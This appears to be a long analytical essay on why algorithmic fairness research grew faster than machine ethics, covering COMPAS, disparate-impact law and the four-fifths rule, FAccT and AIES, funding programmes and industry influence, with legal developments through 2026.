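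The car could have braked without endangering anyone else, so it faced no dilemma. An ethical component would have made no difference unless it also recognised the pedestrian and predicted her path. Even ETHAN, which ranks harms, depends on input from a person or another system to establish that someone is in the way. In Moor's terms, Uber had built a bad implicit ethical agent. The remedies were better perception, working brakes and closer supervision, all of which safety engineers already knew how to specify.

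As a machine ethicist could point out, the design did involve moral choices. Someone at Uber had to decide how many false alarms and sudden stops to accept to avoid a collision. But a regulator can hold the people who made that choice responsible without expecting the car to weigh duties.

Other applications offered even less to build on. The reminder robots the Andersons described were prototypes, and an injury caused by a care robot in ordinary use would probably be treated as a product defect. Autonomous weapons did attract attention, and governments have discussed them at the United Nations since 2014. In 2021 a UN panel reported that a drone able to attack without a link to its operator had been used in Libya, but did not establish that it had killed anyone on its own. The campaign against such weapons mostly asked states to ban them or keep humans in control, which gave researchers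 little reason to build weapons that make moral judgments.

### Attention or attributable harm?

Machine ethics, then, probably did not lack attention. Karthikeyan and Boudourides even think that the media favour stories about sentient machines over those about discriminatory lending. They write about robot rights and do not measure the coverage, but the popularity of the Moral Machine fits their view.

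The lack of harm attributable to poor moral reasoning better explains why machine ethics stayed small. A researcher who cites an injury as evidence for machine ethics has to show that a machine with better moral reasoning would have prevented it, and that a simpler fix would not have worked as well. A fairness researcher only has to show that a system's outputs differ between groups. Sweeney's study contributed to the field even though she never found out whether Google, the advertiser or the public had caused the difference she measured.

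Visible harm therefore depended more on measurable definitions than the usual list of explanations implies. Borden's score would have remained an anecdote if ProPublica had not compared false positive rates. With that metric, ProPublica could turn thousands of court files into a single finding, and researchers could describe what a better system would look like. Machine ethicists had no shared measure for adding up moral mistakes.

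The effect of all this on the number of machine ethics papers is uncertain. The count by Tolmeijer and colleagues ends in 2018, the year of both the Moral Machine paper and the crash, which is too early to show whether either drew people into the field.

### Was the harm visible all along?

The strongest evidence against the scandal theory is that researchers had found similar disparities years earlier. Whiteacre (2006), in *Testing the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R) for Racial/Ethnic Bias*, examined a different risk score among 532 men at a work-release centre in the American Midwest. According to ProPublica's summary, at one cut-off the score wrongly put 42.7% of African Americans in the high-risk group, against 27.7% of whites. The gap shrank at a higher cut-off. ProPublica's reporters took their method of comparing errors from this study. Whiteacre recommended that prisons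 and similar institutions check their own scores, but his study did not lead to a new branch of computer science.

Facial analysis has a similar history. In 2009 the American press reported complaints that Hewlett-Packard's webcams could not detect black faces. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a 2012 study that found lower accuracy for women and black people in face recognition systems used by police, and a 2015 government test that found more errors on women's faces. Their paper added a comparison by skin type and sex together, but lower accuracy for women and black people was already on record.

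The audience may have been what changed in between. In December 2014, NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference, hosted a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency. The workshop announcement, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, cites "growing anxieties" about automated decisions and a White House report on big data that had warned of unintended discrimination. It calls for formal definitions of fairness and for accurate classifiers without discriminatory bias. The organisers raised these questions before the COMPAS story was published.

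Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who spoke on the closing panel, described the discussion in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (mathbabe, 2014). Participants who worked with policymakers wanted examples of what could go wrong, because people respond to stories about innocent victims, and she wrote that "we are on the look-out" for such examples. ProPublica published such a story 17 months later. By then, some of its readers were already interested in the problem and had the skills to turn the story into theorems and experiments.

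Even researchers in the field do not attribute its rise to scandals alone. In *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) write that machine learning researchers launched the subfield partly in response to an article by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst on the limits of existing law.

The objection shows that exposure was not enough, but neither was a ready community. In the year and a half between the workshop and the COMPAS story, papers on bias mitigation remained rare. The same point holds over a longer period in machine ethics, whose researchers had been meeting since 2004 without a comparable case to use. Most plausibly, the COMPAS story mattered so much because it reached people who were prepared for it. However, the evidence for this is a single episode, and Whiteacre's study differed from ProPublica's in more than its audience. It was much smaller, appeared in a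 specialist journal, and came out when far fewer computer scientists worked on machine learning.

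## How much did anti-discrimination law contribute?

American courts had been comparing the outcomes of different groups for more than four decades when fairness research began to grow quickly. Researchers could learn from the courts' rules which groups to compare and how large a gap should cause concern. Companies also had a financial reason to care about these gaps, since they could lose lawsuits over them.

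### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law on employment discrimination, supports two kinds of claim. *Disparate treatment* occurs when an employer intentionally treats someone worse because of a protected attribute. *Disparate impact* occurs, even without intent, when an employer applies the same rule to everyone, the rule excludes one group more than another, and the employer cannot show that the job requires the rule.

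The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power had required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for some jobs. Both requirements disproportionately excluded black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found that the company did not mean to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against it, holding that Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices and not only at employers' motives.

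Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, an opinion hostile to how agencies have applied the doctrine, sets out the three steps of a claim:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
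3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

The disparate impact doctrine suits automated decisions well. It is hard to bring a claim that depends on intent against a classifier, because a classifier has no intent. With disparate impact, an investigator can start by comparing who applied with who was selected.

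### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other agencies adopted common guidelines on hiring tests. Under the guidelines' *four-fifths rule*, reprinted in EEOC's *Information on impact* (2010), the agencies generally regard a selection rate for any group that is less than 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, their term for disparate impact.

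The earlier hiring example had selection rates of 37.5% for group A and 15% for group B. The ratio is 15/37.5 = 0.40, half the rule's minimum of 0.80. To meet the rule while keeping its 375 people from group A, the company would need to shortlist 300 from group B, where only 200 applicants have the licence.

A company that fails the test can still be within the law, but it would have to show that its classifier picks people who can do the job. It could point out that 80% of those it shortlists from each group have the licence. The guidelines also allow for chance. If five people apply from each group and an employer picks two from one and one from the other, the ratio is 0.50, but a single different decision would have made the rates equal. In large samples, a gap that passes the test can still count against the employer if it is statistically and practically significant.

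The guidelines also called for employers to keep records of how their tests affected applicants by sex and by listed racial and ethnic groups. An auditor therefore had a list of protected attributes, a numerical threshold, a liable company and, if the company had kept these records, the data. A machine ethicist auditing a reminder robot had no such help, because no agency had specified how much the robot should respect a patient's autonomy.

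### Law becomes a research problem

The legal materials of 1978 cannot explain why fairness research grew after 2016, because they had already been available for almost 40 years. In 2014, however, several people connected the law to machine learning.

In January of that year President Obama ordered a 90-day review of "big data", the analysis of very large collections of records. The resulting report warned of unintended discrimination. It called for "technical expertise to stop discrimination" and for research into the danger of building discrimination into automated decisions. NeurIPS's announcement of its fairness workshop that December quotes the report and says that the workshop "takes up this call". The organisers could thus present the workshop as an answer to a government request, though they may well have wanted to hold it anyway.

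The legal scholarship came from Solon Barocas, who studies the social effects of data mining, and Andrew Selbst, a lawyer and former electrical engineer. Their paper *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) explained how a hiring model can discriminate without anyone intending it to. The model may learn from prejudiced records or use data that stand in for race or sex. The employer's definition of a good worker may also favour one group.

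Barocas and Selbst then analyzed Title VII and found that much of this discrimination would probably be lawful. Disparate treatment seldom applies because there is no intent to discriminate. Disparate impact looks more promising, but an employer can defend a model by showing that it predicts something relevant to the job, and models are built to predict. Workers would also struggle to trace the source of the problem and explain it to a court.

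The article had an audience before it was published. In October 2014, Cathy O'Neil recommended a draft in a post of the same title on her blog, mathbabe, and summarized its conclusion that existing laws were not equipped for the problem. Barocas and Selbst also explained their argument in a statement to the EEOC while the article was forthcoming. Computer scientists could take the article as a challenge, since they would have to help define a kind of discrimination that the law described poorly. Kusner and Loftus give it part of the credit for launching the subfield.

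### The rule as an algorithm

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) turned the four-fifths rule into a machine-learning problem. In its example, an employer, Alice, selects applicants with a program that she will not show to Bob, an auditor. Bob has only the applicants' data. He tries to predict each applicant's group from the other columns, the only ones Alice's program uses. If those columns do not let him tell the groups apart, her program cannot treat the groups very differently.

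Bob's score is the *balanced error rate* (BER), the average of his error rates on the two groups:

BER = ½ × [P(guess B | G = a) + P(guess A | G = b)]

Guessing by coin toss gives a BER of 0.5. Bob can do better whenever the classifier shortlists group A at a higher rate than group B, by guessing that everyone on the shortlist comes from group A and everyone else from group B. In the hiring example, this guess is wrong for the 62.5% of group A whom the classifier rejects and the 15% of group B whom it shortlists, so BER = (0.625 + 0.15)/2 = 0.3875.

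Feldman and colleagues proved that if a selection fails the four-fifths rule, this kind of guess has a BER of at most ½ − β/8, where β is the share of the disadvantaged group that gets selected. For β = 0.15, the limit is 0.48125, and 0.3875 is well below it. If the best possible prediction from Alice's columns had a BER above 0.48125, Bob could certify that no program that uses those columns and selects 15% of group B breaks the rule.

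The certificate depends on knowing β, as *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) points out, so a high error rate alone does not rule out disparate impact. Suppose Alice shortlists ten of the 1,000 people in group A and nobody in group B. The ratio is zero, the worst possible, but guessing people's group from the shortlist has a BER of (0.99 + 0)/2 = 0.495, hardly better than a coin toss.

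Feldman and colleagues used only the parts of the law that were easy to compute. They acknowledged that disparate impact is not illegal in itself, that the Supreme Court has resisted a "rigid mathematical formula", and that their definition ignores statistical significance. Later work often used the 80% threshold without these qualifications, even though the ratio is only the start of the argument in court. *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024), for example, lists "disparate impact" as a fairness metric with 80% as the usual threshold.

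The 80% rule probably contributed less to the field's growth than its fame suggests. In the survey by Hort and colleagues, the ratio of selection rates was less common than either the difference between those rates or equal opportunity, which does not come from the guidelines. Earlier work by Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, which Feldman and colleagues cite, had also examined the 80% rule but did not lead to rapid growth.

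I think law mattered more by bringing in people and giving them a reason to work together. Legal scholars wrote part of the fairness literature. Lenders and Oloo found that legal scholars often ask whether existing law is adequate for automated decisions in a particular domain, and that they do so more than computer scientists. For instance, one legal author argued that American credit laws from the 1970s give borrowers no right to see the social media data that some lenders now use. Lenders and Oloo also say that new legislation helped drive the field, though they do not test this.

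### Using race to correct for race

Anti-discrimination law conflicts with fairness metrics when a company tries to close a gap between groups. Most methods for closing the gap require knowing each person's group, but Title VII forbids employers from basing decisions on race or sex.

The method of Hardt and colleagues satisfies equal opportunity by giving each group its own cut-off. The Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII, also forbids employers to use different cut-offs for different races or sexes on employment tests, or to adjust the scores on that basis. If a court treated a classifier's output as a test score, an employer who used separate cut-offs to satisfy equal opportunity would break the law. Feldman and colleagues proposed a data repair that has a similar problem. It changes people's recorded attributes until the groups look alike, while keeping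 the order within each group. They noted that their approach resembles selection practices that had come under legal scrutiny.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows that an employer trying to avoid liability for one kind of discrimination can become liable for another. The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, used an exam to choose whom to promote, and white firefighters did better than the others. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled that discarding them was intentional discrimination, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would lose such a suit.

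The Court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Methods like that of Agarwal and colleagues are easier to defend on this basis, because these methods can use race to train a classifier but not to make decisions with it. But the Office of Legal Counsel now argues that even a neutral-looking measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, adding a fairness constraint during training could be illegal too.

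Employers have since lost some protection. Federal guidelines from 1979 described when employers could adopt a race-conscious plan after their own analysis found an adverse impact. The EEOC voted to rescind the guidelines in June 2026, and employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on them as a defence, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). The EU's AI Act is more accommodating in one respect, as it lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

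Barocas and Selbst trace the conflict to two theories of what discrimination law is for. Under *anticlassification*, the law should stop people from making decisions based on race or sex. Under *antisubordination*, it should stop practices that keep disadvantaged groups down, which may require taking race into account. A metric such as demographic parity fits the second theory much better than the first. Like the impossibility theorems, the conflict gave researchers more to write about, such as methods that reduce a gap between groups without using the protected attribute when the decision is made.

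### What law could machine ethics draw on?

The law of armed conflict was the most promising candidate for a comparable role in machine ethics. It requires commanders to distinguish fighters from civilians and to keep civilian harm in proportion to the expected military advantage. A treaty also requires many states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they use it. With funding from the US Army, the roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an *ethical governor*, a component that blocks an armed robot's proposed action if it violates constraints taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

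Arkin therefore had a specification and a government sponsor, which most machine ethicists lacked. But the law binds states and commanders and does not require a weapon to reason. An army can comply by restricting where a weapon operates, leaving the decision to a person, or not buying the weapon. Since 2012, US Defense Department policy has required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

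Ethical rules for driverless cars came closer to being a legal duty. The ban on choosing victims by personal features, mentioned earlier, was one of 20 rules that a German commission published in 2017. Another is that a car should accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. A third is that a standard program cannot settle genuine dilemmas between human lives. In 2021 Germany turned some of these rules into law. A car that drives without a human driver must have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority and does not weigh people by their personal characteristics.

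This is a legal requirement about a machine's priorities, but an engineer can meet it with a short fixed ranking like the one in ETHAN. In Moor's terms, it requires an implicit ethical agent. It applies to only one kind of machine, and neither it nor the law of armed conflict created a general duty to build moral reasoning into machines.

A legislature could create a duty to build robots with good moral judgment even though nobody can define such judgment precisely, since courts routinely apply vague standards such as "reasonable care." But courts apply these standards to manufacturers and need not ask how a robot should have reasoned. Manufacturers therefore had a legal reason to make robots safe, but no separate one to make them able to reason about moral questions.

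### Discrimination law today

New York City has gone furthest in making a fairness metric compulsory. Since July 2023, employers that rely heavily on an automated hiring tool have had to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, as in the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no minimum ratio, so the company in the hiring example could publish its ratio of 0.40 and still comply.

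Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a study presented at FAccT in 2024 and found audit reports from only 18. Outsiders usually can't tell whether the others broke the law or decided that their tools fell outside its narrow definition.

The most important lawsuit is *Mobley v. Workday*, which targets a software vendor instead of an employer. Derek Mobley, who is black, over 40 and disabled, says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs at employers that use Workday's recruiting platform. Workday denies discriminating and says its software considers only job qualifications, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026).

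More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger classes, defined by race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed this in November, arguing that it "made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday also argues that its customers configure the tools differently. If the court agrees, a single ratio calculated across all customers may prove little about how any one applicant was treated.

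The federal government, meanwhile, has turned against the doctrine itself:

- In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability. The EEOC has stopped, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026) describes.
- In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines of 1978 are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone. It would also let an employer defend any practice that rationally serves a valid business purpose, a much easier test than necessity.
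- In August the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases as well, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.
- In October the EEOC sent the White House a final rule to withdraw the parts of the guidelines that probably include the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* gives January 2027 as the planned effective date.

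Title VII remains in force, and private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still bring disparate-impact claims. Some states are also strengthening their own laws. New Jersey has adopted rules on disparate impact that cover automated hiring tools, and Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect.

Legal efforts to prevent algorithmic discrimination can be fragile. In 2024 Colorado passed an act that required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination. Legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026 and kept debating how to narrow it. In a December 2025 order against state AI laws, the president singled out Colorado's and claimed that it might force AI models to produce false results.

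The EU has also delayed some of its rules on AI bias. Its AI Act classifies AI for recruitment and credit scoring as high-risk and requires developers of high-risk systems to check their data for bias. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already regulate.

### Has research weakened where the law has retreated?

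So far there is little sign of a decline. FAccT's submissions rose again in 2026, and researchers probably did most of the work for them after the executive order. This is only weak evidence that law no longer matters, because research takes time to publish, FAccT draws authors from many countries and covers more than fairness, and it does not break down submissions by the law their authors live under. A better test would compare fairness papers from the United States with those from countries where the law has not changed, over several years.

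The retreat may affect companies sooner. In the survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, fewer organisations were working to reduce unfairness in 2025 than in 2024. Respondents came from several regions, so American policy can explain at most part of the fall, but we would expect such a fall if companies audited their systems partly because they feared regulators. If so, fairness research can lose influence even while it grows.

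Statistical evidence of disparities may outlast the disparate-impact doctrine. A large disparity that an employer cannot explain can also be evidence of intentional discrimination, as the National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) points out, and the EEOC still pursues such cases. The greater danger to future audits is the loss of data. The EEOC has proposed to stop requiring employers to keep hiring records by race and sex. In November 2026 it also sent the White House a final rule to abolish the annual reports on workforce make-up that large employers have filed for nearly 60 years. Some states require their own records, but elsewhere an auditor may find that the employer never recorded applicants' race or sex.

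## Did conferences and funding cause the growth or follow it?

Machine ethicists were meeting more than a decade before fairness researchers had their own conference, and they also had books, journal issues and some large grants. This weakens the last of the usual explanations, which is that fairness grew faster because its researchers had a conference.

### Machine ethics met first

In 2002 a conference on systems research in Baden-Baden, Germany, hosted a workshop on ethical decision-making in humans and AI. Iva Smit chaired it, and Wendell Wallach co-chaired it with her for several years afterwards. Participants included Colin Allen, the Andersons and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2004 Gianmarco Veruggio chaired the first symposium on *roboethics*, the ethics of building and using robots, in Sanremo, Italy. In 2005 the Andersons organised the AAAI symposium in Arlington, Virginia. AAAI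 lists papers for it on topics ranging from a mobile robot based on utilitarianism to the legal status of nonbiological machines.

In 2006 the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* published a special issue on machine ethics, which included Moor's classification of ethical agents. Books on the subject followed in 2009 and 2011, and MIT Press published the anthology *Robot Ethics* in 2012. A philosophy journal prepared an issue on machine ethics for the centenary of Alan Turing's birth that year. The issue included one paper on whether a "metric of evil" could help military decision-makers and another on whether a computer could be a moral agent without being a moral patient.

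| Year | Machine ethics | Fairness research |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Workshop in Baden-Baden | |
| 2004 | Roboethics symposium in Sanremo | |
| 2005 | AAAI symposium | |
| 2006 | Special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* | |
| 2009 | *Moral Machines* | Early methods for demographic parity |
| 2011 | Cambridge anthology | Definition of individual fairness |
| 2014 | $7.5 million from the US Navy | First FAT/ML workshop |
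| 2018 | AIES, open to both fields | AIES, and the first FAT* conference |
| 2019 | | FAT* joins the ACM; first NSF–Amazon call |

If meetings and books were enough to make a field grow, machine ethics should have grown first.

### What the early meetings lacked

Formal proceedings can't explain much of the difference in growth between fairness and machine ethics before 2018. Computer scientists build their careers largely on papers in the proceedings of well-known conferences, and AAAI published the papers from its machine ethics symposium as a technical report, which counts for less. But the first fairness workshop had no formal proceedings either.

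That workshop, known by its initials as FAT/ML, had the advantage of being held at NIPS in Montreal in December 2014, where someone who had come to present a new kind of neural network could walk in. According to mathbabe, the turnout was large. AAAI held its machine ethics symposium in Arlington, apart from its main conference, so researchers had to make a special trip and probably went only if they already cared about the subject.

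The organisers also described fairness in terms this audience knew. NeurIPS's announcement included questions such as how to design classifiers that are expressive but easy to interpret, and whether a classifier stays accurate once people know which signals it relies on. A machine learning researcher could start on either question without reading any moral philosophy. She could then submit the result to NIPS itself, as Hardt and colleagues did with equal opportunity in 2016, while a machine ethicist with a new deontic logic had no similar outlet nearby.

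The workshop also introduced people who had been working separately. Researchers had published methods for fair classification by 2011, but Cathy O'Neil recalled that when she left her job that year to study these questions, she knew of nobody else working on them. At the workshop she met computer scientists, lawyers and people who advised civil rights groups. Sorelle Friedler presented a precise way to tell whether a set of attributes still reveals a person's race, and Michael Tschantz reported that Google showed simulated men far more ads for coaching towards highly paid jobs than it showed simulated women.

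Several of the same people later ran the conference. Solon Barocas, who organised the workshop with Moritz Hardt, was general chair of FAT* in 2018, and Friedler co-chaired its programme committee. Machine ethics also had a stable core of organisers, so continuity alone does not distinguish the two fields.

Job prospects may have mattered more to students. A doctoral student who could train classifiers and measure their errors was employable at almost any large technology company, whether or not it had a fairness team. A student who had formalised Kantian duties had fewer options outside universities and military research. This plausibly influenced students' choices, but I know of no survey that measured the effect.

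### Did FAT* start the growth?

The first FAT* took place at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018. In a press release, the organizers said they expected more than 450 people and announced 17 peer-reviewed papers, two fewer than the machine ethics symposium had in 2005. The proceedings appeared in a series attached to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The conference joined the ACM, the main international society for computing, in 2019 and was renamed ACM FAccT after the 2020 meeting.

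By then the growth had already begun. In the count by Hort and colleagues, papers on bias mitigation more than doubled in 2017, the year before the conference. Some researchers may have written papers in 2017 to submit to FAT*, but it accepted too few to account for much of the increase. The FAT/ML workshops are a more likely cause because they started in 2014. No quick rise in papers followed, but a delay of two or three years is about what we would expect if a workshop recruits people who then have to start new projects.

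The press release describes the conference as a product of earlier growth. It says FAT* would bring together a "burgeoning technical research community" with scholars from other fields, and it credits FAT/ML and several workshops on related topics, such as recommender systems and language processing. The organisers had a reason to make the community sound lively, but the list of workshops is easy to check.

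A conference can still sustain growth it did not start. FAT* gave authors a publication their departments would recognise, reviewers who already accepted fairness as a subject, and awards. One of its first two best paper awards went to work on the trade-off between accuracy and fairness in classification, and the other to a study of software that helps child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls to investigate. Newcomers could see from these awards that the field rewarded both theorems and case studies.

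### A conference open to both fields

Machine ethicists got a similar opportunity three weeks before FAT*. The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) opened in New Orleans in early February 2018, alongside AAAI's main conference. AAAI had held a workshop of nearly the same name in San Francisco in 2017 (researchr, *AI, Ethics, and Society, Papers from the 2017 AAAI Workshop*, 2017). The new conference published its proceedings in both societies' digital libraries. It therefore offered the archival publication and central location that earlier machine ethics meetings had lacked.

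AIES also welcomed machine ethics. Its call for papers, *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, lists "moral machine decision making" and "building ethical AI systems" alongside fairness and transparency. At AIES 2018, Iyad Rahwan and Edmond Awad gave the first invited talk of the main programme, presenting the Moral Machine as a step towards "universal machine ethics". Registration sold out at more than 300 people, according to a retrospective, *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018).

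Machine ethicists did publish at AIES. dblp, an index of computer science papers, lists a 2019 AIES paper by Bertram Malle, Paul Bello and Matthias Scheutz on what an artificial agent would need to follow social norms. Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord, who work with formal logic, also published there that year. Machine ethicists had other outlets too, such as a 2018 AAAI spring symposium that invited papers on moral decision-making in autonomous systems.

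If the lack of archival proceedings and a central venue had been the main thing holding machine ethics back, the field should have grown quickly after 2018. There is little sign that it did, but the evidence is incomplete because the count by Tolmeijer and colleagues stops that year. AIES is also an imperfect test because machine ethicists shared its programme with people who studied jobs, law and fairness, whereas FAT* was built around fairness, accountability and transparency. A dedicated conference might have helped machine ethics more, but filling it every year would have been difficult for a field that published ten papers on implementations in its best year.

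AIES has lasted, and the proceedings of its ninth edition, in Malmö, Sweden, are dated October 2026 (AAAI, 2026). A lasting venue evidently does not guarantee growth in every subject it covers.

### What FAccT published

In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) examined all 224 papers from the conference's first four years, including 38 extended abstracts. They read and labelled each paper, used software to find groups of words that tend to occur together, and mapped which papers cite which. A paper could have several labels, and they labelled 69% of the papers as dealing with fairness, 26% with transparency, 26% with accountability and 17% with long-term impact.

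The other two methods produced similar results. Four of the 22 topics the software found were about fairness, and fairness in machine learning formed one of the largest clusters in the citation map. Among the 75 papers that used an existing dataset, Adult, COMPAS and German Credit were again the most common. None of the ten largest clusters was about moral reasoning in machines, although a few papers on that subject could be in the broad cluster for social science, ethics and accountability.

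The 69% comes to about 155 fairness papers. That is about a tenth of the 1,570 that Lenders and Oloo counted across computer science and law, though their count also includes later years. So most fairness research appeared outside FAccT. If the conference made the field larger, it probably did so far more by giving people a shared identity and a place to meet than by publishing their papers.

Laufer and colleagues also emailed a questionnaire to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, and 60 replied (6.5%). On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents gave an average of 3.95 for how far FAccT had exposed its members to ideas from other disciplines. They gave a lower average, 3.11, for the effect of mixing disciplines on peer review. They rated algorithm development highly for intellectual merit but lower for its benefit to society and as a future priority.

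One respondent complained that FAccT was poorly integrated with philosophy because its research was so technical. Another worry was that a separate conference could isolate people who care about values from the main technical conferences and so limit the field's influence on ordinary machine learning. There were few replies, all from people who chose to answer, so the averages are a weak guide to what the community thought, though the complaints still show what some insiders noticed.

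### Who paid for the research?

The best-known public programme for fairness research was a partnership between Amazon and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic science. The first call offered about $7.6 million for six to nine projects of up to three years (NSF, 2019). In Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021), an NSF official put the whole programme at about $20 million, half of it from Amazon. NSF said the 2022 winners would receive up to $9.5 million.

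The programme followed the field's growth. In its call for proposals, NSF partly justifies the programme by citing the 2018 Philadelphia workshop on the frontiers of fairness. It also suggests that applicants prove that certain fairness criteria are mutually inconsistent, which Chouldechova, and separately Kleinberg and colleagues, had done before the programme existed. But the same official said that NSF had been funding research on fairness "for some time", so earlier grants may have contributed to the increase in 2017.

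Machine ethicists could apply in principle, since the call listed "ethical decision-support and decision-making systems" among its topics. But every project had to be "clearly driven by fairness considerations" and needed a lead researcher with expertise in computer science. NSF also returned any proposal without a section on evaluation. An engineer who wanted to build a care robot that weighs a patient's wishes against the patient's health would have had to turn the project into one about fairness and explain how to test it.

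Machine ethics had received a large grant five years earlier. In 2014 the US Office of Naval Research announced $7.5 million over five years for researchers at Tufts, Brown, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and other universities to study how robots could reason about right and wrong. NSF and Amazon offered almost exactly the same amount in their first call. Money alone was therefore not enough to start rapid growth. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because the Navy paid for one large collaboration, while NSF and Amazon funded many independent teams, each of which could train students and compete with the others.

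Bias research still received more grants per paper than research on robot rights and moral status. The dates suggest that the extra funding was at least partly a result of the field's success. Funders could see an active field with recognisable problems and hundreds of possible applicants.

### Did industry shape the field?

Companies employed fairness researchers before they sponsored the conference. Cynthia Dwork was at Microsoft when she and her colleagues defined individual fairness in 2011, and Moritz Hardt was at Google when he co-wrote the paper on equal opportunity. In 2018 IBM released AI Fairness 360, a free toolkit of metrics and methods, and Google released a tool for comparing a model's results across groups. These tools came too late to start the growth, but they made fairness methods easier to use and gave companies a reason to hire people who understood them.

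By 2022 FAccT and one of its sponsors were closely connected. Microsoft sponsored the conference that year and listed 17 accepted papers, a keynote speaker and nine steering committee members as its own contributions (Microsoft, 2022). Some of the nine, including Dwork and Barocas, also had university posts.

Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) argue in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* that industry had gained too much control of the conference. Technology companies sponsor it and employ many of its organisers, so they can present themselves as committed to ethics without facing the people their products harm. Young and colleagues compare this with medicine, where reviews have found that trials funded by drug companies tend to favour the sponsor's product even when the methods are sound. Companies can achieve this by choosing the questions and leaving unfavourable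 results unpublished.

Their main example is a 2021 FAccT paper on Pymetrics, a company that sells software for screening job applicants. Pymetrics paid researchers at Northeastern University to audit the software and agreed on its scope with them. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. The audit found that the software met the four-fifths rule, and Pymetrics advertised the software as "independently audited".

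The paper disclosed the funding and stated that Pymetrics did not alter the audit's methods or results. Young and colleagues reply that such a paper would probably not have been submitted if the results had been bad. They add that reviewers may not have known about the funding, because FAccT hid authors' names during review and did not yet require full disclosure. I think they are right that the audit should not count as independent. But the company page they cite for the marketing claim dates from May 2020, before FAccT published the paper, so it does not show that Pymetrics needed the conference's approval to make the claim.

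Sebastian Benthall, a researcher who attended the first conference, observed in *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018* that few papers directly criticised large technology companies and that many instead examined software used by local governments. Buolamwini and Gebru's paper was an exception. Benthall suggested that the companies' power might explain the pattern. Access could be another reason, since a researcher can request public records from a county but not from Google.

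Industry funding did not stop FAccT from suspending Google's sponsorship in March 2021, after Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led the company's Ethical AI team, lost their jobs there. VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship* quotes Michael Ekstrand, one of the organisers, on the executive committee's decision. Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts exit* reports that he described it as a pause while the conference reviewed its sponsorship policy. DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google, stayed on the list of sponsors. The next year FAccT published more detailed disclosures of who had funded each paper.

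Young and colleagues list 11 sponsors for 2019, of which five were technology companies and six were foundations or other philanthropic organisations. The list doesn't include amounts, so it cannot show whose money mattered most. Some respondents to Laufer and colleagues' questionnaire wanted to limit the role of company researchers, while others hoped FAccT would find a way for those researchers to contribute.

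Corporate influence may have shaped what fairness researchers studied, for instance by favouring work on adjusting a model over work on whether anyone should use it. But it poorly explains why machine ethics stayed small. A company that wanted harmless research could have funded machine ethics even more safely, since building a program that weighs Ross's duties does not expose discrimination in any existing product. Companies paid for fairness research because their products had measurable disparities that lawyers and journalists were looking for.

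### After the company cuts

Several companies have since reduced these teams. Twitter laid off most of its machine learning ethics team in November 2022. Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in early 2023 but kept its central Office of Responsible AI, and Meta broke up its Responsible AI team later that year. Companies rarely publish staff numbers for this work, so it is hard to tell how many people still do it or whether they have moved to safety and product teams.

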